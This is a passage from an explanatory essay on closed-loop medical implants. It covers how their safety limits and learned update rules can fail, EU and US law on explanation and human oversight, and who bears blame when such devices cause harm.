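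| Remote monitoring | That something is wrong, when the patient has not noticed | The cause and the right action, supplied by someone at the clinic |

Every row leaves some work for a person, and the FDA does not let manufacturers assume that the person will do it. If a manufacturer instructs users to recognize an emerging danger and intervene, the agency wants test results showing that this adequately controls the risk. Such results are hard to produce for a harm such as impulsiveness, which the patient may not recognize, and a manufacturer without them would need another safeguard. The agency also suggests that trainees experience automation failures in simulation, including their own complacency.

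### Within the limits and still wrong

A limit prevents treatment that would be harmful at any time, but it does not ensure that the treatment suits the patient at a particular hour. The earlier patient's adaptive DBS could deliver between 2.2 and 2.7 milliamps, and both values are safe for her. But if she needs 2.7 in the morning and gets 2.2, she may be stiff until noon even though the device stayed within its limits. Stecher's device frequently dropped to its lowest permitted current.

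If the current a patient needs is also within the limits, the error can never be larger than the gap between them:

error ≤ upper limit − lower limit

For this patient, the largest possible error is 0.5 milliamps. Her clinician could set the limits at 2.4 and 2.5 to keep the current from falling to 2.2. But the current would then always be at least 0.2 below the 2.7 she needs in the morning. Tightening the limits reduces the possible error, but it also reduces how much the device can adjust to her needs, and eventually turns it back into an open-loop device.

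Signal checks do not solve this problem, because the device can meet its target perfectly and still deliver the wrong treatment. Marks and colleagues give an example from spinal cord stimulation. When the patient changes posture, the spinal cord moves relative to the recording electrodes as well as the stimulating ones. The recorded response therefore depends on two things:

recorded response = activity in the nerve fibers × strength of the pickup

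Suppose the target is 100, the activity is 100 and the pickup is 1. The patient moves, the cord comes closer to the electrodes, and the pickup rises to 1.25. The controller lowers the current until the recorded response is 100 again. The activity is now 100 ÷ 1.25 = 80, a fifth less than intended. The screen shows a steady response on target, the current is within its limits, and no alarm sounds. Marks and colleagues say that this effect can explain why stimulation feels inconsistent to patients when they shift posture, and that designers should compensate for it.

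Even perfect control of nerve activity would not guarantee pain relief. The recorded response shows roughly how many fibers the pulse activated, but it is not known to measure pain. Some patients get relief from stimulation too weak to produce a consistent response. The patient's own report of pain is therefore still necessary.

A prompt report that the current has been stuck at its lower limit would reveal many badly chosen thresholds. It would miss a current that moves up and down normally but at the wrong times, which someone can detect only by comparing the current with a second source, such as the patient's diary.

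### Rules that change after approval

If a manufacturer retrains a device's learned rule after testing, the old test results may no longer apply. But a full new review of every small improvement could leave patients with a worse rule for years. A predetermined change control plan is a compromise. Before the device goes on sale, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what risks they could create. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. Other significant changes still need their own review.

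Suppose the plan for updating a seizure detector allows new weights but not new inputs or stronger stimulation. Each new version must also catch at least as many seizures as the old one on a fixed set of 1,000. Of these, 900 follow a common pattern and 100 follow a rare one.

| Version | Common seizures caught (of 900) | Rare seizures caught (of 100) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 810 | 80 | 890 |
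| New | 850 | 60 | 910 |

The new version passes even though it misses twice as many rare seizures as the old one. A patient who has only that kind would be worse off after the update. A good plan would set a minimum for each important group as well as for the total. It would also specify when to go back to the old version and how clinicians will learn that the rule has changed. Without that notice, a neurologist might keep explaining a patient's symptoms by a rule that the implant no longer uses.

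Marks and colleagues recommend keeping the safety functions separate from the part that learns. The limits, signal checks and fallback setting would stay fixed while the manufacturer updated the model that chooses a setting within those limits. The model would be locked between updates, so that the same inputs always produced the same output. If its accuracy fell during use, the system would alert someone, call for human review or return to a tested fallback. This design limits the harm a bad update could do. An update could still make treatment worse within the limits, so the manufacturer would have to monitor patients' symptoms as well as the device's performance.

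Automated insulin delivery is an early test of the approach. In the United States, the glucose sensor, the algorithm and the pump can come from different companies. According to Marks and colleagues, a company with a clear change plan can combine a newly cleared sensor or algorithm with the other parts without further review, but an update to an existing algorithm requires the same clinical evidence as the original. They also report high rates of recalls and adverse events after these systems go on sale, and say the source of a problem can be hard to find when the parts come from several companies. The ability to swap parts quickly makes it more important to record which versions a patient was using when something went wrong.

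### Giving the patient a say

An implant could also let the patient decide before it acts. In *Neural Implants and the TRICK to Autonomy*, Kiener and Douglas imagine NeuroGuard, an epilepsy implant that predicts seizures and can prevent them with electrical pulses. An app tells the patient about each planned intervention, and the patient can refuse it. In their first example, a journalist named Maria goes from weekly seizures to one or two a year. She is less anxious, and she keeps control over what happens in her brain.

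The design works only if Maria has time to answer. If a seizure is seconds away, she may not get her phone out of her bag in time, so the designer has to choose what the implant does when she doesn't respond. If it waits for permission, it can't protect her while she sleeps, and if it goes ahead, she can veto it only when she is looking at the screen. The number of prompts is also a problem. The RNS patients in the Pittsburgh audit averaged nearly 950 logged events a day, and answering a prompt for each one would take about 80 minutes a day at five seconds per prompt.

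Asking the patient first could work for slower changes. An adaptive stimulator could propose a new upper limit for the coming week, and an insulin pump can prompt a user to confirm a mealtime dose. In these cases the patient has time to think and often has information the device lacks, such as a plan to go running after lunch.

Even with enough time to use it, a veto can make some patients worse off. Kiener and Douglas describe a scientist, Maya, whose fear of a predicted seizure is almost as disabling as the seizure. She chooses a mode in which the implant acts without telling her. Kiener and Douglas would give priority to telling patients what an implant does in general. They recommend telling a patient about each intervention only when it helps that patient. Maya's choice is reasonable, but she can no longer notice if the implant intervenes too often. Her clinic could check the log for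 her and contact her only if the pattern changes.

Another of their patients, Daniel, finds a setting that makes him profoundly calm. He chooses it more often and at higher intensities, until the search for calm dominates his life. Limiting the settings he can select would contain the harm, though he could still spend every day at the maximum. Letting patients turn treatment down freely but not up would suit Daniel, but not someone with Parkinson's disease who becomes stiff and falls when the current is low. A person with diabetes can likewise be harmed by too little insulin as well as too much. Designers have to work out whether turning it up or down is safer for each treatment, and sometimes for each patient.

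The hardest cases involve devices that affect the judgment a patient would use to refuse them. Kiener and Douglas imagine a second implant, EmoTune, that detects extreme emotions in people with bipolar disorder and dampens them. Robert, who has one, considers a stressful job far from his family, friends and therapist. Whenever he begins to worry about the move, the implant calms him. He takes the job and his health suffers. Even if he had a veto, he might not use it, because the implant suppresses the worry that would prompt him to.

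Victor, a pianist, loses his passion for music after receiving the same implant. The implant later begins to make his hands less dexterous. Other treatments would spare his playing, but he no longer cares about it, so he agrees to continue with the implant. He may pass every standard test of his capacity to decide. Kiener and Douglas argue that his doctors should still not simply accept his answer, because the implant may have caused the indifference that led to it. They suggest talking with him several times over a period, or weakening or pausing the implant while he decides.

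These patients are all imaginary, so they show how a veto could fail but not how often it would. The real DBS patients described earlier make the problem plausible, since some felt well while behaving in ways that alarmed their families. Pausing the implant is a sensible test, but it may bring back the illness, and some effects of stimulation continue after it stops.

Kiener and Douglas also propose asking patients before treatment how doctors should handle their later consent. Victor could have said at that point that his music mattered to him and that losing interest in it should count as a possible side effect. A patient about to start adaptive DBS could name a relative to watch for changes in character. If the relative reported one, that would be enough for the clinic to arrange a trial of the fixed setting, even if the patient felt well.

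## What does the law require, and who answers for harm nobody could foresee?

A clinic can choose whether to make an arrangement like this, but the law could require manufacturers to make devices understandable and hospitals to appoint people who can oversee them. The European Union has adopted such rules for products that use AI, but in December 2026 they did not yet apply to medical devices. American law requires companies to provide a reviewable explanation only if they want their software exempt from regulation as a device.

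### The EU AI Act

The AI Act (2024) sets its heaviest duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Some fall on the provider, which develops the system, and others on the deployer, which uses it. A hospital can be a deployer, but a patient using a device at home is not one, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional use.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 13*). According to Sovrano and colleagues, the provider's instructions must cover the system's accuracy, limitations and known risks, the measures for human oversight, and how to collect, store and interpret the system's logs.

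Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). These people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice anomalies, interpret the output and stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, and to stop the system in a safe state.

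The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people the right to get "clear and meaningful explanations" from a deployer about an AI system's role in certain decisions and about the main elements of those decisions. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The EU's Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) puts closed-loop treatment devices in its highest risk class. Guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group, which brings together national device authorities, treats devices in that class and the two middle classes as high-risk under the AI Act if they are or contain AI systems (MDCG, 2025).

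The Act does not cover a device without an AI system, however dangerous the device is. It defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, and its preamble excludes systems that only follow rules defined solely by people. The threshold rule in adaptive DBS probably falls outside this definition, because a clinician sets the thresholds and engineers wrote the rest. Articles 13 and 14 would then not help a patient whose threshold is badly chosen, even though that patient may be as unable to tell what the device is doing as a patient whose device uses a learned rule.

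Article 86 does not help people with implants either. It covers only systems listed in the Act's Annex III, for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage, whereas medical devices count as high-risk under Annex I. It also requires a decision by the deployer, and the hospital makes no decision when an implant raises its own current at home. A patient moved down an emergency queue by triage software may therefore have a right to an explanation under Article 86 that a patient with a brain implant lacks.

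### Postponed until 2028

Articles 13 and 14 were due to apply to AI in medical devices from August 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, postponed this to August 2, 2028, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

Some devices sold after that date will still be exempt. A manufacturer that has lawfully sold even one unit of a model before then can keep selling that model until it significantly changes the design. A model launched in July 2028 could reach new patients in 2035 without having to meet Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, which might include some devices used in public hospitals. The exemption also gives manufacturers a reason to delay improvements that require a significant design change, since the change would trigger all the duties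 at once.

The Commission must also decide by August 2, 2027 where device law already protects people as well as the AI Act does, and can relax the matching AI Act duties in those cases. The duties it can relax include those in Articles 13 and 14, but not Article 26's requirement that deployers assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

A separate reform could change these rules again. In December 2025, the Commission proposed giving the MDR precedence over the AI Act for medical devices, which would effectively move the AI requirements into device law, according to a specialist quoted by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. The industry group MedTech Europe reports that Parliament wanted this change in the July amendment, but the Council, which represents national governments, insisted on keeping both sets of rules.

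Parliament's health committee voted on December 3, 2026 to keep most of the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. That day TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing bodies, warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members have a commercial interest in those checks, but the warning may still be right. The committee's vote does not change the law, so the August 2028 date still applies.

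### What patients can ask for now

Until 2028, people in the EU mainly rely on older laws. Whether or not a device uses AI, the MDR requires instructions that cover its purpose, performance, remaining risks and side effects in language its users can understand. These instructions describe how the device behaves in general, so a patient can learn from them that stimulation may slur speech, but not why the current rose on a particular day.

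The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, may offer more. It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision based on their personal data has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Sovrano and colleagues argue that closed-loop implants can meet this test, but devices that leave the final action to a person do not. On this reading, a patient's right to an explanation is stronger when the device acts alone. The AI Act is meant to leave this right in place. AlgoSoc points out that the Act's Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation.

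The argument is more convincing for some decisions than others. An insulin dose that leaves someone unconscious clearly has a significant effect, but a rise of 0.1 milliamps may not. If a hundred small rises together make a patient reckless, it is hard to say which decision the patient should ask about.

| Law | What it offers | Position for a closed-loop device in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MDR | Instructions on use, risks and performance | Applies |
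| GDPR | Information about the logic of significant automated decisions | Applies if the device's decisions are significant enough |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Information for deployers | From August 2, 2028, if the device uses AI |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Design that allows effective oversight | From August 2, 2028, if the device uses AI |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Explanation of a deployer's decision | Does not cover devices that are high-risk only through Annex I |

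Article 4 of the AI Act already applies to hospitals that use AI. It originally required them to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since July 2026 they have only had to take measures to support staff's AI literacy, and they need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The duty does not extend to patients.

### Would Article 14 make oversight effective?

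Article 14 uses the word "effectively", which invites comparison with the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight.

| Condition | What Article 14 requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The overseer can disregard, reverse or stop the system | An implant has often acted before anyone can disregard its output |
| Epistemic access | The overseer can understand the system's limits, monitor it and interpret its output | How soon the overseer must notice a problem |
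| Self-control | The overseer is aware of the tendency to over-rely | Whether awareness is enough for someone who is tired, bored or overworked |
| Fitting intentions | Nothing explicit | Whether the overseer wants to reduce the risk |

The article does best on the first two conditions. The phrase "safe state" is especially useful for adaptive devices because it means a manufacturer cannot assume that switching the device off is safe. For a stimulator, the safe state may be a fixed current that a clinician has already tested.

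The biggest difficulty is deciding who oversees the device. Under Article 26, a deployer appoints the overseer, which makes sense for software on a hospital ward. But an implant goes home with the patient, and at night only the patient or a relative can intervene. A hospital could appoint a trained neurologist and receive excellent instructions, yet the person holding the handset might get only the patient leaflet. Article 14 requires oversight measures to suit the system's autonomy and context of use. Regulators could read this as requiring a design that patients can oversee, although the text does not clearly say so.

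### The American test

The United States approaches the same problem by asking which software needs regulation at all. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device. To qualify, it must meet four criteria:

- It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a system that acquires signals.
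- It displays, analyzes or prints medical information.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional.
- It enables the professional to independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on it.

A program that suggests a drug based on a patient's chart, and cites the guideline it used, could qualify. Analyzing a signal disqualifies a program, so one that suggests a stimulator setting from recorded brain activity could not qualify, no matter how clearly its suggestions were explained.

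Adaptive devices fail several parts of the test for exemption. They process a continuous stream of measurements, they deliver treatment instead of recommending it to a professional, and nobody can review the basis of a change before it happens. Even an app that only suggested insulin doses would not be exempt if its suggestions went to the patient, because the exemption covers recommendations to professionals.

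The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. It recommends that the software or its labeling describe in plain language the intended use, the inputs, the underlying logic and data, and the results of clinical validation, but a developer doesn't have to disclose every parameter. The FDA is concerned that a professional making an urgent decision may not have time to review the basis for the software's recommendation. The revised policy is more lenient about otherwise eligible software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against it.

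Software can meet the test if a professional is able to review its reasoning, even if they would not catch a mistake. In the experiments described earlier, people often followed wrong advice even when it came with an explanation. The exemption therefore gives patients weak protection from errors in software that relies on it.

The FDA reviews an adaptive device that fails the test, but nobody has to be able to follow the device's decisions. The agency can approve an opaque device on evidence from trials and engineering tests. In effect, American law accepts regulatory review in place of a clinician's review of each decision.

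### Matching explanations to legal duties

If the law requires an explanation, the manufacturer still has to choose how to produce one. Sovrano and colleagues tried to work out which explanation methods would meet which legal duties. A legal expert on the team read the MDR, the GDPR and the AI Act and identified 11 purposes for the explanations they require, such as understanding risks or contesting a decision. The team then matched these purposes to the questions that different methods answer. A closed-loop device can fall under all three laws, so its explanations may have to serve all 11 purposes.

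| Method | Purposes it can serve | What they are |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate model that imitates the original | 9 | All except the consequences of decisions and the accuracy of outputs |
| Counterfactual | 5 | Contesting a decision, changing a future one, detecting anomalies, understanding why, interpreting outputs |
| Attribution for the whole model | 5 | Risks, conditions of use, anomalies, how to use the system, its general logic |
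| Attribution for one output, such as SHAP or LIME | 4 | Contesting a decision, detecting anomalies, understanding why, interpreting outputs |

No method explains the consequences of a decision, so the team concludes that people must explain them manually. For a patient, the consequences may matter most. Someone with a stimulator needs to know what a higher current could do to their speech, but the model that chose the current may contain no information about speech. Accuracy also has to be measured through ordinary testing.

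The table is useful for planning, but it shows only that a method answers the right kind of question, not that the answer is faithful or that anyone will use it well. The weaknesses of surrogates and attribution described earlier still apply.

Sovrano and colleagues treat RNS as covered by all three laws, and note that stimulation at the wrong time or place could cause pain or sensory disturbances. That classification is reasonable for an implant with a learned detector, but more doubtful for one whose detectors a physician tunes by hand, given how the AI Act defines an AI system.

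Explaining a particular decision also requires the data behind it. European data protection authorities advise organizations to give the reasons for a decision or the criteria they relied on, without complex details of the algorithm. For adaptive DBS, it would be enough to say that the current rose because the signal stayed above 500 units for two seconds. But at home the Percept stores ten-minute averages, which can't show a two-second change, so nobody could give that explanation a month later. A legal right to an explanation would be much more useful if manufacturers also had to keep enough of the signal to provide one.

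### Blame and the responsibility gap

Philosophers usually set two conditions for blaming someone for a harm. The person must have caused or contributed to it and known enough about what they were doing. Ignorance excuses them only if it was not their own fault. The philosopher Holly Smith discussed a doctor who damages a premature baby's eyes with too much oxygen. He did not know of the danger, but would have if he had read the latest issue of his medical journal.

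In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". If a machine changes its own rules as it operates, its makers and operators may be unable to predict or control what it does, so it seems unfair to blame them. The machine can't be held responsible either, which leaves nobody to answer for the harm it causes.

Suppose a company tests an implant that uses machine learning to detect seizures in 300 patients and finds no dangerous failures. It then sells the implant to 10,000 people. One woman's brain activity resembles nothing in the test data. The implant misses every seizure she has, and she drowns during one in the bath. The engineers could not have predicted her case. Her neurologist could not interpret the model, and she had no reason to distrust it.

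The gap is smaller than it appears, because the company could foresee harm to somebody even though it could not foresee harm to this woman. By the calculation used earlier for rare harms, 300 patients without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate of about 1%, or 100 people among 10,000. The company can fairly be asked whether the benefits justified that risk, whether it warned patients not to bathe alone, and whether it looked for implants that detected suspiciously little. If it did nothing to find such cases, its ignorance resembles that of Smith's doctor.

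If everyone took reasonable care, it may be right to blame nobody. People in medicine already accept this for rare drug reactions. But a family that has lost someone may still want an explanation, a change to the device and compensation, and none of these requires anyone to be morally at fault.

### Who pays

Product liability law can make a manufacturer pay for harm without proof that it was negligent. A new EU directive is due to apply this rule to defective products, including software, sold after December 9, 2026. Under the directive, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect if the patient shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. This helps patients harmed by opaque devices, because they do not have to explain a model that even experts struggle to follow.

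The directive still lets a manufacturer escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, although member states can limit this defense. The period over which that knowledge is assessed includes any time when the product was still under the manufacturer's control. A company that keeps updating an implant may therefore not be able to rely only on what was known when the implant was sold.

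American patients can have a harder time getting compensation. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the FDA's most demanding form of approval blocks many state-law claims that a device should have had a safer design or a better label. Adaptive DBS and RNS both have this kind of approval. Patients can still sue if the manufacturer violated the FDA's requirements, but if a device meets every requirement and fails in a way no one anticipated, the patient may get nothing from the manufacturer.

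### Blaming the overseer

When a failure is hard to trace, the nearest person is easy to blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, and a human operator can similarly protect a company by taking the blame for an automated system they barely controlled.

Oversight rules could make this worse by assigning responsibility to people who lack the information to prevent harm. Suppose a hospital names a neurologist as the overseer of 200 implants and gives her a dashboard of ten-minute averages. A brief artifact raises one patient's current, and he falls. The dashboard could not have shown her the artifact, but she could be blamed because she is the named overseer. A patient's wife could be blamed in the same way if the clinic asked her to watch for changes in his character but nobody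 told her which changes mattered.

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested how much responsibility overseers feel when a machine limits their choices. They recruited 280 people online and analyzed data from 274. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos from an autonomous delivery drone. After 30 seconds, a sound signaled a critical situation, such as bad weather, and when the video stopped, six possible actions appeared. A simulated AI system had grayed out the options it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the participant's group. Participants had seven seconds to pick an action or reject them all.

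In the first nine situations, the right action was always available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced at least one. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how responsible they, the AI system and its developer were.

People with one option felt less responsible than people with two, four or six (p < 0.001 for the overall difference among the groups). They also felt that they had caused less and known less. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly among the other three groups, so two options seemed to be enough to make people feel responsible.

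Limiting the options improved decisions only when it left people no real choice. People with one option were faster and more accurate than the other groups, but people with two were not significantly more accurate than people with six. Participants rejected all the available actions in fewer than 2% of decisions. Faas and colleagues suggest that rejection was a pseudo-choice because it could not resolve the situation.

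They conclude that designers can remove bad options without reducing people's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. But in the tenth situation, no option could have saved the drone, and people with several options may still have felt responsible for the crash. Their ratings may also reflect earlier crashes that they could have prevented, so the experiment cannot show whether they felt responsible for this one. A patient who can adjust the current slightly might similarly blame themselves for a bad week when the current they needed was outside the range available to them.

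The experiment used novices and a simulation with no real consequences. It measured how responsible people felt, which can be more or less than how responsible they were. An overseer with one button may feel blameless despite having ignored an obvious warning. The drone also signaled each emergency with a sound, whereas people with implants often have to notice a problem without one.

To allocate responsibility fairly, a clinic could write down before treatment who will check which records, how often, and what those records cannot show. A neurologist overseeing 200 implants would then answer for a review she skipped, but not for an artifact her dashboard could not display.

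### Could the device be responsible?

Another response to the gap is to hold the device itself responsible. In 2016, Kellmeyer and colleagues raised the possibility that a sufficiently complex closed-loop device might count as a moral agent, and Tesink and colleagues returned to the question in 2026. The idea has some appeal because, if a device selects its own actions and neither its makers nor its user could have predicted them, the device seems to be the most direct source of any resulting harm.

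Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders argued in 2004 that an artificial agent can be a moral agent without having a mind, provided it interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without direct outside input, and can change the rules by which it does so. An insulin pump that senses glucose, sets doses and updates its own baseline might meet these criteria on a generous reading. Few people would think the pump had done wrong if it gave too much insulin, which suggests that the criteria don't capture what people normally mean by moral responsibility.

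Most philosophical accounts reserve moral agency for beings with abilities that adults usually have and that young children, animals and computers lack. These typically include understanding moral reasons and acting on them. When a stimulator lowers its current, it does not recognize that someone is suffering, and complexity alone would not give it that ability. An implant with a million parameters may be harder to predict than one with two thresholds, but unpredictability does not make something a moral agent.

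Ordinary people may be more willing to blame machines. Participants in the drone study held the AI system and its developer about equally responsible, and Faas and colleagues infer that participants treated the AI as a moral agent. Some may have meant only that it helped to cause the crash, as a driver might say the brakes were responsible. Faas and colleagues warn that overseers who see an AI system as a moral agent might wrongly assume its recommendations account for moral considerations.

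Blaming the device could also let its makers escape responsibility too easily. An implant cannot apologize, pay compensation or redesign itself in response to criticism. The most obvious sanction would be to switch it off, but the patient would suffer the consequences.
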